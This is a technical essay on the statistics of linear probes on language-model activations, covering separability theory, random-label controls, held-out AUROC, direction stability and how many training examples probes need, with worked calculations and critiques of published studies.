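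People may apply a result to a different population from the one sampled, such as a random list of names that includes the partly known entities missing from Ferrando and colleagues' dataset. Kumar and colleagues tested how well their rankings of methods carried over to commercial models that do not reveal their activations. For the eight methods that worked on both open and commercial models, the average rank correlation between the two kinds of model was 0.08, even though the intervals for the best methods were only about 0.01 wide.

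## Theory of the training set: how many entities it takes to find a direction

The intervals discussed so far mostly treat the probe as fixed, but its weights also depend on which entities were sampled for training.

### Cover's counting theorem

Cover (1965), in *Geometrical and Statistical Properties of Systems of Linear Inequalities*, worked out when a linear probe can separate its training examples whatever their labels. Take p points in N dimensions. There are 2^p ways to label them with two classes. The points are in general position if every set of N or fewer of them is linearly independent, which rules out coincidences such as two identical points. The number of labellings that a flat boundary through the origin can separate is then

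C(p, N) = 2 × [C(p−1 choose 0) + C(p−1 choose 1) + … + C(p−1 choose N−1)]

where each term in the brackets is a binomial coefficient. A probe with an intercept has a boundary that need not pass through the origin, which counts as one extra dimension.

For lines anywhere in a plane, N is therefore 3, and general position means that no three points lie on a line. Three points have eight labellings, all separable. Four points have 16 labellings, and the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 separable ones. If the four points form a square, the two that are not separable put one pair of opposite corners in one class and the other pair in the other. For six points, the formula gives 32 out of 64, exactly half.

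*Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* (Orhan, 2014) proves the formula by adding one point at a time. If a boundary that separates the old points can pass through the new one, a tiny shift can put the new point in either class, so one separable labelling becomes two. Otherwise, the new point can go in only one class, and the labelling still counts once. Forcing a boundary through a given point removes one dimension, so C(p+1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N−1). Adding a fourth point in the plane therefore gives 8 + 6 = 14 separable labellings.

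When there are no more points than dimensions, the sum includes every binomial coefficient and all 2^p labellings are separable. At twice as many points as dimensions, it includes exactly half of the total. In high dimensions the change is abrupt, as these figures for the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B (without an intercept) show:

| Training points, both classes together | Share of labellings that are separable |
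|---|---|
| Up to 2,304 | 100% |
| 4,400 | 99.9% |
| 4,608 | 50% |
| 4,800 | 0.3% |

A study with 100 entities per class has 200 points, so some linear probe will separate them perfectly even if the labels are random. The same is true with 1,000 per class. Real data can break the assumption of general position. If two prompts produce the same activation but have opposite labels, no probe can separate them. If the activations lie in a 300-dimensional subspace, 300 replaces 2,304 in the formula.

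Many boundaries can separate the same training points perfectly but classify new points differently. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, called a new point ambiguous if two such boundaries put it in different classes. With random labels and no more training points (p) than dimensions (N), every new point is ambiguous. When p is well above 2N, the ambiguous share is about 1/(p/N − 1), or 11% with ten times as many training points as dimensions. For Gemma 2 2B, that is 23,000 training points.

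If these numbers applied to real classes, a few hundred entities would be far too few for probing. Cover noted that patterns of the same class tend to cluster and that training methods tend to place the boundary midway between the classes, neither of which the calculation takes into account. A probe depends on both to work on new entities.

### Random labels as a control

Since training scores are uninformative, a researcher can shuffle the labels, refit the probe and score it on held-out examples. The held-out score depends on what the shuffled labels are attached to.

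Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, brought random labels into probing. They studied ELMo, an early language model, with probes that predict each word's part of speech from 45 tags. For the control task, they drew a random tag for each distinct word and used it at every occurrence, in both training and test sentences. A probe can succeed at this only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. They called the difference between real and control accuracy the probe's selectivity:

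| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, weight matrix limited to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The nonlinear probe gained 0.1 points on the real task but was far better at memorising, so its score is weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change how layers compare. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6 against 97.2) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because word identity is harder to read from the second layer. Training on fewer sentences raised selectivity for parts of speech, since the general rule takes fewer examples to learn than thousands of arbitrary tags. But training on fewer sentences significantly lowered real accuracy on a harder task about sentence structure.

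In a study of known and unknown players with several prompts per player, the equivalent control gives each player a random label. If the researcher splits the data by player, the control probe should score close to 0.5. *Refit the Probe* (2026) describes a similar control that shuffles the labels of whole sequences. On a task with two equally common answers, the mean control accuracies were between 0.498 and 0.502, while the real probes scored at least 0.9997.

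A probe might also exploit cues other than identity, such as position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports probes that predict whether an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning will work when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels only among activations at the same position. The real probes' AUROCs exceeded those of the controls by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, and the difference was positive for all 50 probes.

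Researchers disagree somewhat about how to interpret selectivity. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on a control task must come from the probe alone. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.5% at predicting random tags assigned to words, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, although another test in the same paper suggested the opposite. A word's identity is usually present in its activation, so a high control score partly reflects the representation.

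A probe that relies on a confound can also have high selectivity, because shuffling the labels breaks their connection with the confound too. The monitoring probe from the previous section, whose AUROC of 1.00 depended on a single tag in the prompt, would have had the highest possible selectivity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, therefore goes too far in treating high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property.

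### Held-out AUROC for a difference of means

Random labels show what a probe scores when there is no signal. To calculate how well it does when there is a signal, suppose that the activations of each class follow a spherical Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The centres of the two distributions are a distance δ apart in d dimensions, and the researcher has n independent training examples per class. Along the line between the centres, δ equals Cohen's d.

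The learned direction w is the difference between the two sample means. It equals the true difference μ, which has length δ, plus an error. Each sample mean has variance 1/n in each dimension, so the error has variance 2/n, and its squared length across all d dimensions is about 2d/n. In high dimensions the error is nearly perpendicular to μ, so the squared length of w is about δ² + 2d/n.

New examples get a score by projection onto w. The mean scores of the two classes differ by w·μ, which is about δ², and within each class the scores have a standard deviation equal to the length of w. The difference between a random positive score and a random negative one is then normally distributed, with mean δ² and a standard deviation √2 times that length. The AUROC is the probability that this difference is above zero:

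AUROC ≈ Φ(δ² / (√2 × √(δ² + 2d/n)))

As n grows, the term 2d/n goes to zero and the AUROC approaches its ceiling, Φ(δ/√2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

For δ = 2 and d = 2,304 with 100 examples per class, 2d/n is 46.1. The denominator is √2 × √50.1 = 10.0, and Φ(4/10.0) = 0.66. The calculation for other sample sizes gives:

| Training examples per class | Held-out AUROC | Held-out accuracy |
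|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.61 | 58% |
| 100 | 0.66 | 61% |
| 200 | 0.71 | 65% |
| 500 | 0.78 | 71% |
| 1,000 | 0.83 | 75% |
| 10,000 | 0.91 | 83% |
| Unlimited | 0.92 | 84% |

The accuracies come from a result in *High-dimensional classification using features annealed independence rules* (Fan and Fan, 2008), which studied tumour classification from thousands of gene measurements and a few dozen patients. When the classes are equal in size and all variances are 1, the paper's bound on the error rate gives an accuracy of about Φ(δ² / (2√(δ² + 2d/n))), which has the same form as the AUROC formula. Even when each coordinate of the mean is estimated accurately, thousands of small errors add up, a problem Fan and Fan call noise accumulation. They also proved that classifying data by projecting it onto a random direction almost always does no better than chance.

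The same direction does far better on its own training examples. The distance between the two classes' training scores, in standard deviations, equals the length of w, which is 7.1 with 100 per class and gives an AUROC within a millionth of 1. With random labels, the length would be 6.8 and training separation would still be practically perfect, but the held-out AUROC would be 0.5.

In this model, the layer contains enough information about familiarity for an AUROC of 0.92. A researcher who trains on 100 entities per class and measures a held-out AUROC of 0.66 might wrongly conclude that the layer contains only weak information. A larger test set would make the estimate of 0.66 more precise but would not reveal that it is 0.26 below what the layer allows.

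The error in the estimated direction has the same squared length as the signal when n = 2d/δ², which is 1,152 examples per class for δ = 2. Far below that number, the AUROC is approximately Φ(δ²√n / (2√d)), so doubling the dimension doubles the number of examples needed for a given AUROC, and halving δ multiplies it by 16. With 100 examples per class, the AUROC is 0.92 at δ = 4 and 0.54 at δ = 1, where the ceiling is 0.76.

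### Why real activations behave differently

Galeone and colleagues perfectly separated invented from real entities in 2,304 dimensions with about 50 training examples per class. Under the spherical model, a difference of means would probably do this only if the classes were about eight standard deviations apart. They may be that far apart, especially if invented names differ from real ones in more than familiarity, but real activations are also far from spherical.

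If the variance differs between directions, the formula becomes

AUROC ≈ Φ(δ² / (√2 × √(vδ² + 2T/n)))

where v is the variance along the line between the centres and T is the sum of the squared variances over all directions at right angles to each other, as found by a principal component analysis. In the spherical case, v is 1 and T is d. If instead only 50 directions have a variance of 1 and the others hardly vary, T is about 50. With δ = 2 and 100 examples per class, the AUROC rises from 0.66 to 0.90, close to the ceiling. The dimension that matters is the number of directions with appreciable noise, which can be much smaller than the length of the activation.

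But a few very noisy directions can do more harm than thousands of ordinary ones, because T contains squared variances. Suppose 20 directions have a standard deviation of 10, perhaps because they encode topic or sentence length, and the rest have a standard deviation of 1. Then T is about 202,000, and the same 100 examples per class give an AUROC of 0.52. Low effective dimension therefore helps only if the remaining directions are not much noisier than before.

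Sorscher and colleagues' formula for the error of classifiers trained on a few examples has a similar structure. *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex* applies it to brain activity. The error depends on the distance between the centres of the two concepts, the spread of each concept, the number of directions in which they vary, and how closely this variation aligns with the line between the centres. If the overall spread is fixed, variation in more directions reduces the error because each direction has less variance. More training examples shrink several of the noise terms, but not the variation of new examples along the line between the centres, which corresponds to v above.

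The number of examples needed also depends on whether the underlying network has been trained. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* describes tests in which a linear classifier learned to distinguish two unfamiliar kinds of object, such as coatis and numbats, from one or a few images of each. The classifier was very accurate when it used the features of a trained vision network, but poor when it used those of a randomly initialised network or the raw pixels. Training may likewise arrange a language model's activations so that some properties take few examples to find, but the property a researcher chooses may not be one of them.

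Regularisation, which penalises large weights, is another way to manage with fewer examples. With a very strong penalty and balanced classes, logistic regression gives nearly the same direction as a difference of means. A weaker penalty allows less weight on noisy directions, but these have to be identified from the same examples. Estimating all their variances and covariances directly would involve about 2.7 million numbers for Gemma 2 2B. Fan and Fan point out that the classical method based on this estimate can't be applied when there are more dimensions than examples.

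One recommendation is to keep only the features that differ most between the classes. In an illustration with 100 observations and 1,000 features, *Challenges of Big Data Analysis* (2013) shows the classes separating well with 2 or 40 selected features, but with 200 the accumulated noise outweighs the signal. Choosing a single SAE latent is the extreme case, with only one feature kept. The term 2d/n does not apply to the latent because its direction does not come from the labelled entities.

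Wrong labels increase the number of entities needed. If a random 10% of the labels in each class are wrong, the distance between the labelled class means shrinks to 80% of δ. The learned direction is then about as good as one learned from 64% as many correctly labelled entities. These random errors don't change the direction the estimate approaches as n grows, so more training data can make up for them, unlike errors in the test labels.

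### How much the direction itself varies

Some uses of a probe need its direction as well as its scores. Steering, for example, adds the learned direction to the activations, along with its estimation error. A concept activation vector is a probe direction that separates examples of a concept, such as images of stripes, from random examples. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2026) analysed how much this direction changes when the researcher draws new examples.

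The analysis uses n fixed concept examples and N random examples, and lets N grow. The main theorem covers logistic regression with a penalty on the squared weights. Let β_N be the fitted weights and β_∞ the weights they approach as N increases. Then √N × (β_N − β_∞) approaches a normal distribution with mean zero. Under one further technical condition, the variance of the fitted weights, summed over all dimensions, falls in proportion to 1/N.

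One condition is that the random examples surround the concept's average, so that some lie beyond it in every direction. Another is that the fitted weights approach a fixed limit, so the theorem assumes that the direction converges and establishes only how fast. A difference of means needs no such conditions. Its total variance is exactly the summed variance of a single random example divided by N, at any sample size.

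The concept examples stay fixed throughout, so β_∞ is the best direction for those examples but may not be the best for the concept. If a researcher samples both classes, the squared error of a difference of means in the spherical model is d/n1 + d/n0. With 50 known names and an unlimited supply of unknown ones, this error is 2,304/50 = 46.1, the same as with 100 of each. The held-out AUROC at δ = 2 would stay at 0.66 however many unknown names the researcher added. In separate experiments, Wenkmann and Garreau found that adding concept examples also generally stabilised the direction.

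The variance of the fitted vectors fell roughly as 1/N in experiments on image, table, text and image-text models, including a small language model, SmolLM2 1.7B. For each N from 10 to 300, the experiments measured the variance across 50 vectors fitted on different random examples. The result held across fitting methods. Stronger regularisation reduced the variance, while changing the optimiser's starting point made almost no difference.

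The 1/N rule fits some results better than others. For one layer of the image-text model CLIP, the curve fitted to the logistic regression results is 6.72/N + 0.0788. This curve falls by a factor of about 7 between N = 10 and N = 300, whereas a pure 1/N rule would give a factor of 30. Most of the remaining variance at N = 300 comes from the constant. Knowing the rate is also not enough to tell whether a direction is precise enough, because that depends on the size of the variance relative to the squared length of the signal. In the spherical example with 100 per class, the variance is 46.1 and the squared length of the signal is 4.

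### Stable scores and stable directions

Suppose two researchers draw separate samples of the same size and each compute a difference of means. In the spherical model, the cosine between their directions is about δ² / (δ² + 2d/n), where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. The cosine between either direction and the true one is the square root of this. For δ = 2 and d = 2,304:

| Training examples per class | Cosine with the true direction | Cosine between two studies |
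|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| 10,000 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

With 100 per class, the two directions are almost perpendicular, but their true AUROCs will nearly always lie between 0.63 and 0.68, because the error has a similar length in every sample even though it points in a different direction. The researchers would agree about how well the classes can be separated but disagree about individual names, because the correlation between their probes' scores within a class would be only 0.08.

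A probe can score almost perfectly without finding a stable direction. With δ = 8 and 50 examples per class, the expected AUROC is 0.9999, but the cosine between the directions found by two such studies is 0.41, an angle of 66 degrees. The probe would be an excellent detector on names like those in the study, but much less reliable as a steering vector or as evidence about which direction the model uses.

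Conversely, a vector can stabilize while a score computed from it remains variable. Researchers often use a concept activation vector to compute a TCAV score, the share of a class's inputs for which a small step along the vector raises the model's score for that class. For stripes and zebras, this is the share of zebra images whose zebra score rises after a small step along the stripes vector. Wenkmann and Garreau found that the TCAV score often stayed about as variable as before while the vector stabilized. They attribute this to the TCAV score counting only the sign of each effect. If the effect is close to zero for many images, a tiny change in the vector can reverse its sign. *α-TCAV* (2026) likewise notes that the 1/N rule for the vectors need not hold for TCAV scores.

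For a stable vector, they therefore recommend taking a difference of means on as many random examples as possible. For a stable TCAV score, they recommend dividing the random examples into several sets and averaging the scores computed from each, since the variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of sets.

A researcher can estimate the stability of a difference-of-means direction without collecting new data by splitting the training entities of each class in half at random, computing a direction from each half, and taking the cosine c between the two directions. The directions from two new studies of the full size should then have a cosine of about 2c/(1 + c). If splitting 100 entities per class gives c = 0.25, the expected cosine between full-size studies is 0.40, and the cosine with the true direction is about the square root of that, 0.63. Averaging c over many random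 splits reduces the noise from the choice of halves. As with training and test sets, all prompts about an entity have to stay in the same half.

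## Experiments that vary the number of training examples

The formulas in the last section describe idealised activations, so they give only a rough idea of how many examples a particular probe needs. Researchers measure how many it needs with a learning curve. They train the probe on subsets of increasing size, score each version on the same test examples, and repeat this with several random subsets at each size.

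### Planning a dataset from a pilot study

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, proposed a way to plan sample sizes for probing studies that compare, for example, how accessibly two language models encode verb tense. A researcher collects a small pilot dataset, trains both probes on it and notes the difference in accuracy. A formula then turns this difference into a recommended number of training examples.

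They tested the method on SentEval, a large collection of sentence classification tasks. They drew subsets with 128 to 32,768 training examples per class and kept the training, validation and test sets in a 4:1:1 ratio. The test sets therefore had 64 to 16,384 examples across both classes.

Both probes classify the same test examples, so Zhu and colleagues compared them with McNemar's test, which uses only the examples that exactly one probe gets right. If the first probe alone is right on *a* examples and the second alone on *b*, the statistic is (*a* − *b*)²/(*a* + *b*), and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. If *a* is 55 and *b* is 22 in a test set of 256, the accuracies differ by 13 percentage points and the statistic is 14.1. With 64 test examples and a similar split of 14 and 6, the statistic is 3.2, which is not significant.

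To estimate power, they repeatedly drew samples from the test examples, ran McNemar's test on each, and counted the share of significant results over several training runs. Like any power estimate from a pilot, this treats the observed difference as the true one. The table shows two of their comparisons. One sets BERT, an early language model, against a copy of BERT that they had damaged with 200 steps of training on scrambled text. The other sets BERT against GloVe, an older method that gives each word a fixed vector. All counts are for both classes together:

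| Comparison | Difference in accuracy across pilots | Test examples needed for 80% power | Recommended training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT and damaged BERT, detecting swapped words | 0.088 to 0.149 | 256 | 17,331 to 49,647 |
| BERT and GloVe, detecting tense | 0.009 to 0.049 | between 1,024 and 4,096 | 158,315 to 4,600,037 |

Every recommended size had enough power, but only because the recommendations were far too high. A test set of 256 examples goes with 1,024 training examples, so the recommendations for the first comparison are 17 to 48 times what was sufficient. For the second comparison, they are 10 to 280 times what was sufficient.

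The recommendations also depend heavily on the pilot, because the recommended size is inversely proportional to the square of the pilot difference. The 4.6 million comes from a pilot with 4,096 test examples and a difference of 0.9 percentage points. A pilot four times as large gave a difference of 3.2 points and a recommendation of 373,513. Zhu and colleagues attribute such swings to training runs that stopped before finding the best possible probe. In small pilots, sampling error alone is enough to cause them. If two equally accurate probes disagree on 20% of examples, their measured accuracies on 64 test examples will differ by about 4.5 points on average.

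A standard approximation for McNemar's test gives the required number of test examples more directly. For 80% power, it is about 7.8 × D/Δ², where Δ is the true difference in accuracy and D is the share of examples that exactly one probe gets right. This gives about 140 examples for a difference of 13 points and a D of 30%, and about 1,500 for a difference of 3.2 points and a D of 20%. Both figures fit the simulated results, although the values of D are assumptions. The approximation still requires a guess at Δ, and a guess based on a pilot too small to measure Δ will be unreliable.

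### An error in the bound

The recommended sizes come from a result in learning theory. With probability at least 1 − δ, the accuracy of the trained probe is within

√(2 × ln(2F/δ) / n)

of the best accuracy that any probe of its type could reach. Here n is the total number of training examples, and F is the number of different probes that training could produce. F is finite because a computer typically stores each weight in 32 bits, which allows 2^32 values. Zhu and colleagues set this bound equal to half the pilot difference and solve for n.

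For activations with 4,096 numbers, a logistic regression probe has 4,097 weights, including the intercept. Each weight has 2^32 possible values and varies independently, so F, the number of possible probes, is (2^32)^4,097. The paper instead puts F at 2^32 × 4,097, which is like counting 2 × 3 = 6 probes for three weights with two possible values each, when there are 2³ = 8. With δ at 10⁻⁸ and 65,536 training examples, the paper's F gives a bound of 0.039, which would put the trained probe within four percentage points of the best one. The correct F gives a bound of 1.67, which rules nothing out because two accuracies can never differ by more than 1. For the 768 numbers of a BERT activation, the correct bound is 0.72, which is hardly more useful.

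These corrected values were recalculated from the printed formula and do not appear in the paper. With the correct count, the recommendations for logistic regression on BERT would be about 356 times as large, and the smallest in the table would rise from 17,331 to about 6 million. The paper's count also means that the size of the probe has almost no effect on the recommendations. A small neural network with 15,401 weights would need only 6% more data than a logistic regression with 769, but with the correct count it would need 20 times as much.

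The error does not affect the simulated power results, which do not use the bound. They are still the most useful part of the study for planning, along with a test in which Zhu and colleagues added random noise to GloVe vectors. Distinguishing the noisy vectors from the originals took 1,024 test examples when the noise had a variance of 0.1 and up to 16,384 when the variance was 0.03.

### When two probes look equal

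Zhu and colleagues also compared logistic regression with a small neural network on the swapped-words task. Even 16,384 test examples did not give enough power to distinguish the two probes. They concluded that the comparison "collapses", meaning that the two configurations are effectively identical and that more data would not help. They recommend suspecting a collapse whenever the difference in a pilot experiment is very small, such as half a percentage point.

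A non-significant result does not justify this conclusion. The average difference in the largest subset was 1.3 points. By the approximation above, detecting a true difference of this size takes about 9,000 test examples if the probes disagree on 20% of them, and about 19,000 if they disagree on 40%. The size of the largest test set is between these numbers, so the test could have missed a real difference.

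The same inference would have been wrong for a task about sentence length in the paper's appendix. The power to distinguish the same two types of probe was too low with 768 test examples but sufficient with 3,072, so someone who used only 768 could have mistaken low power for a collapse.

A researcher who wants to claim that two probes are equally good can decide in advance what difference would be too small to matter, then check whether the confidence interval for the difference lies within that range. With 16,384 test examples, if the probes disagree on 20% of them, the interval extends 0.7 points on either side of the estimate, so an estimate near zero is good evidence that the difference is under one point. With 256 examples, the interval extends 5.5 points on either side, which is too wide to support most claims of equality.

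### Choosing a method when labels are scarce

Because the directions of SAE latents are learned from unlabelled text, probes built on them should need fewer labelled examples than probes on raw activations. In a blog post that preceded their larger study, Subhash and Josh described a two-week project that tested this idea on just over 60 datasets. They reported an advantage for SAE probes when there were fewer than about 100 training examples.

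The advantage disappeared in the larger study, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which used 113 datasets with two classes each. The tasks include deciding whether an athlete plays basketball, whether a historical figure is male, and whether a message is spam. The main experiments used activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. For each dataset, the researchers trained probes on 20 training set sizes, from 2 to 1,024 examples in total, and kept the test set the same. The test sets had at least 100 examples and averaged 1,945.

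To build an SAE probe, they ranked the latents by how much their mean activation differed between the two classes in the training data, kept the top 16 or 128, and fitted a logistic regression to them. The alternatives were five standard classifiers trained on the raw activations, including logistic regression and a neural network. For each dataset and sample size, they selected the method with the best validation AUROC and recorded its test AUROC. They did this once with only the standard classifiers and once with the SAE probes added. The gain from SAEs is the difference between the two test scores.

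This design imitates the position of a researcher who does not know in advance which method will work best. It also prevents a method from winning because someone chose it on the test set. But validation uses up examples, so the procedure has to change with the size of the training set:

| Training examples in total | Validation examples |
|---|---|
| Up to 3 | The training examples themselves |
| 4 to 12 | Two held out at a time |
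| 13 to 128 | One of six folds at a time |
| More than 128 | A fixed 20% |

Adding SAE probes brought no average gain at any sample size. With few training examples, most methods had a perfect validation AUROC, so the selection step could barely distinguish them. With 24 examples, each fold holds about two per class, so an AUROC of 1.0 means only that four pairs are in the correct order. With two or three examples, the validation score is computed on the training data, and almost any probe can separate so few points. Kantamneni and colleagues broke ties in favour of SAE probes, so these were often selected when data were scarce. At these sizes, the experiment mostly measures what happens when a researcher switches to an SAE probe without evidence that it is better. If SAE probes had a large advantage with few labels, this tie-breaking rule should have produced a visible gain.

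One possible reason for the lack of a gain is that the relevant latents have to be chosen using the same few labels. The SAEs had between 16,000 and a million latents. With one example per class, the top 128 are the latents that differ most between two prompts, whether or not the difference is related to the class.

The average over 113 datasets is much more precise than any single comparison, because small differences on a test set of 100 examples mean little. But the datasets are not fully independent. In 21 of them, the task is detecting a two-word phrase such as "living room" or "credit card", and others repeat the same question for different American states or New York boroughs. The main results also held for Llama 3.1 8B on the same datasets.

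*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) likewise found no advantage for a more specialised method, ICS, in small samples. Across 20 domains and calibration sets of 2 to 200 examples, regularised logistic regression matched or beat ICS at every size. With 10 examples, logistic regression was ahead by a negligible 0.003 on average. The paper also found that CCS, a method that trains without labels, scored 0.917 when its layer was chosen using labelled examples and 0.69 when the layer was chosen without them.

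Changing the prompt may improve a probe's accuracy more than changing the classifier. Tillman and Mossing (2025) found in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* that probes became significantly more accurate when the model's input included a prompt about the property of interest. They expected the benefit to be greatest with little training data. Researchers can use this method only if they can rerun the model on the text.

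### A few positives and many negatives

When a property is rare, a researcher may have thousands of negative examples but only a few positive ones. Adding negatives to the training set can improve the probe, but only up to a point, just as extra negatives in a test set soon stop narrowing the confidence interval.

In the spherical model from the last section, if the classes start at equal size, adding unlimited negatives halves the squared error of a difference of means. Doubling both classes has the same effect. With 5 positives, raising the negatives from 5 to 50 achieves 90% of that reduction. If the probe is far below its ceiling, halving the squared error raises an AUROC of 0.60 to about 0.64, and one of 0.70 to about 0.77. Close to the ceiling, it raises the AUROC very little.

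Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested this on two tasks. They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B to recognise spam emails, and probes on Llama 3.3 70B to detect answers that contradicted what the model had said when asked neutrally. They used 1 to 150 positive training examples with either an equal number of negatives or all the available ones (1,750 for the first task and 340 for the second). They repeated the training with 10 random seeds that reshuffled the data, and tested the probes on equal numbers of positives and negatives.

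The table shows how much training with all the negatives added to the AUROC, and to recall at a false-positive rate of 1%. The values are averages over the five types of probe with the highest AUROCs:

| Test data | Positives in training | Change in AUROC | Change in recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | 1 to 10 | +0.045 | +0.093 |
| Spam emails | 50 to 150 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| Honesty | 1 to 10 | +0.055 | +0.034 |
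| Honesty | 50 to 150 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
| Spam text messages, after training on emails | 1 to 10 | +0.012 | −0.031 |
| Spam text messages, after training on emails | 50 to 150 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

The AUROC gains on the first two tasks agree well with the theory. They are about as large as doubling the sample would produce, and they shrink as the number of positives grows. The honesty task also had too few negatives to halve the squared error with 150 positives, where going from 150 to 340 negatives reduces it by only 28%. For text messages, the extra emails helped little or did harm, which suggests that the probes partly learned what normal emails look like.

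Extra negatives can improve the probes without making them "reliable". A gain of 0.045 in AUROC could take a probe from 0.60 to 0.645 or from 0.90 to 0.945, and only the second would be of much use. The paper plots the AUROCs and their variation between seeds, but its text doesn't give the number of test examples. Without that number, a reader can't calculate a confidence interval for the AUROC or for recall, which a small test set measures even less precisely.

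Someone with three examples of misbehaviour trains on one draw, not the average of ten, so a claim of reliability needs the results of the worst draws. Even if all 10 seeds had produced a good probe, the failure rate could still be as high as 26%. The seeds in this study change which examples the probe sees. Seeds that change only the random start of training matter much less once there is plenty of data. In auxiliary tests in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), the best seed beat the median one by only 0.011 on average, while the best type of probe beat a linear probe by 0.109.

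The test data were also easier to classify than the data in real monitoring. Tyagi and Heimersheim kept only emails that Gemma classified correctly when asked whether they were spam, so asking the model would have given a perfect score. The filter separates the probe's ability to read information from whether the model has that information, but it removes the difficult cases.

The 2025 workshop version had a milder title, *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*, and the discussion in the current version says only that it "may be possible" to train useful probes this way. The data support that wording better than the new title. They also support including the spare negatives when there are 10 or fewer positives and the probe will run on the same kind of text.

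Tyagi and Heimersheim also increased the number of positive examples by having another language model write additional spam. For the five best probes, doubling the positives in this way raised the AUROC by 0.026, about as much as doubling the number of real ones. Increasing the positives ten or twenty times made the results worse. On inspection, some of the generated emails were very similar to each other, so they added little variety to the dataset.

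### Where learning curves level off

Several papers from 2026 report that a few hundred labels are enough. In *PARALLAX* (2026), two probes for detecting hallucinations came close to their best performance on the TruthfulQA benchmark with 250 labels. An ensemble was more sensitive to small training sets, and its AUROC at 65 labels was low and varied widely. A detector in *Thermodynamic Signatures of Reasoning* (2026) had an AUROC of 0.84 with 100 labels and 0.86 with the full training set. Both were measured on the same 1,000 test items, so the confidence interval for each AUROC has a half-width of about 0.02, but this half-width does not apply to the difference between them.

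It is easy to declare a plateau too early. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model needs an external tool and concluded that the gains diminish after half of the 900 training examples. These are the averages over its six models:

| Training examples in total | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| 90 | 0.854 |
| 225 | 0.908 |
| 450 | 0.921 |
| 900 | 0.936 |

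Going from 225 to 450 examples added 0.013, and going from 450 to 900 added 0.015. The gain per added example shrank, but the gain per doubling stayed about the same, so the curve had not levelled off at 900.

Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, studied why some curves level off much sooner than others. The probes read activations from Gemma 3 27B and had to detect high-stakes situations, replies that could harm a person, or replies that follow the user's instruction. Four language models wrote the training conversations. The tests used 14 separate sets of conversations, mostly drawn from existing datasets, with eight random draws of training data at nearly every size. Averaged over the four models that wrote the data, the AUROCs were:

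| Training examples per class | High-stakes | Harmful | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| 15 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| 40 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| 85 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| 295 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.84 |

Checkervarty fitted a smooth curve to each set of results and calculated the half-gain size, the number of examples at which the probe has made half of its total improvement. The median was 11 per class for the first two properties and 82 for instruction following. Individual values are much less certain because each fit has four parameters and only six or seven sample sizes. For a third of the curves, the interval around the half-gain size spans more than a factor of ten.

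These numbers don't include the development sets, which were used to decide when to stop training every probe, even those trained on five examples per class. The development sets contained 290 to 1,908 labelled conversations from the same sources as the tests. A researcher with only ten labelled conversations could not follow this procedure and might get a worse probe.

The main finding is that the three properties differed in how well probes transferred between kinds of situation. Each test set represents one kind, such as a medical conversation or a refusal. When the training examples were all of the same kind as the test set, the typical half-gain size was between 7 and 17 examples in total for all three properties, so instruction following was not much harder to learn within a single kind. Probes trained on one kind of generated conversation and tested on the others had a median AUROC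 of 0.98 for high-stakes situations, 0.86 for harmful replies and 0.80 for instruction following. With real conversations, the values were 0.87, 0.75 and 0.59. Checkervarty estimates that poor transfer explains 79% of the gap in half-gain size (on a logarithmic scale) between instruction following and the other two properties with generated data, and 66% with real data.

Checkervarty proposes a planning rule for the half-gain size, the number of examples that brings a probe halfway to its plateau. With K kinds of example and an average transfer AUROC of T, the half-gain size for one kind increases by a factor of about 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T). For four kinds of entity and a transfer AUROC of 0.75, the factor is 2.5, or about 18 to 43 examples in total. The rule was within a factor of two of the measured value on 12 of 14 test sets with real data and 8 of 13 with generated data. It is based on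 only three properties and doesn't predict how many examples the probe needs to reach its plateau.

More examples can make a probe worse. In one case, Llama 3.3 70B wrote instruction-following data from a general prompt that did not describe the test situations. The probe's AUROC rose from 0.57 with 5 examples per class to 0.78 with 40, then fell to 0.71 with 295. The probe may have been learning Llama's writing style.

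Knowledge about entities seems to transfer poorly too, at least for probes that predict errors. *From Signals to Transfer* (2026) trained linear probes on biographies to estimate the uncertainty of Qwen 3 8B, then tested them on biographies and other subjects. The values in brackets are standard errors:

| Test data | 64 training examples | 128 training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies, same distribution | 0.648 (0.020) | 0.724 (0.020) |
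| Books | 0.569 (0.036) | 0.535 (0.037) |
| Cities | 0.545 (0.023) | 0.618 (0.022) |
| Movies | 0.624 (0.026) | 0.645 (0.025) |
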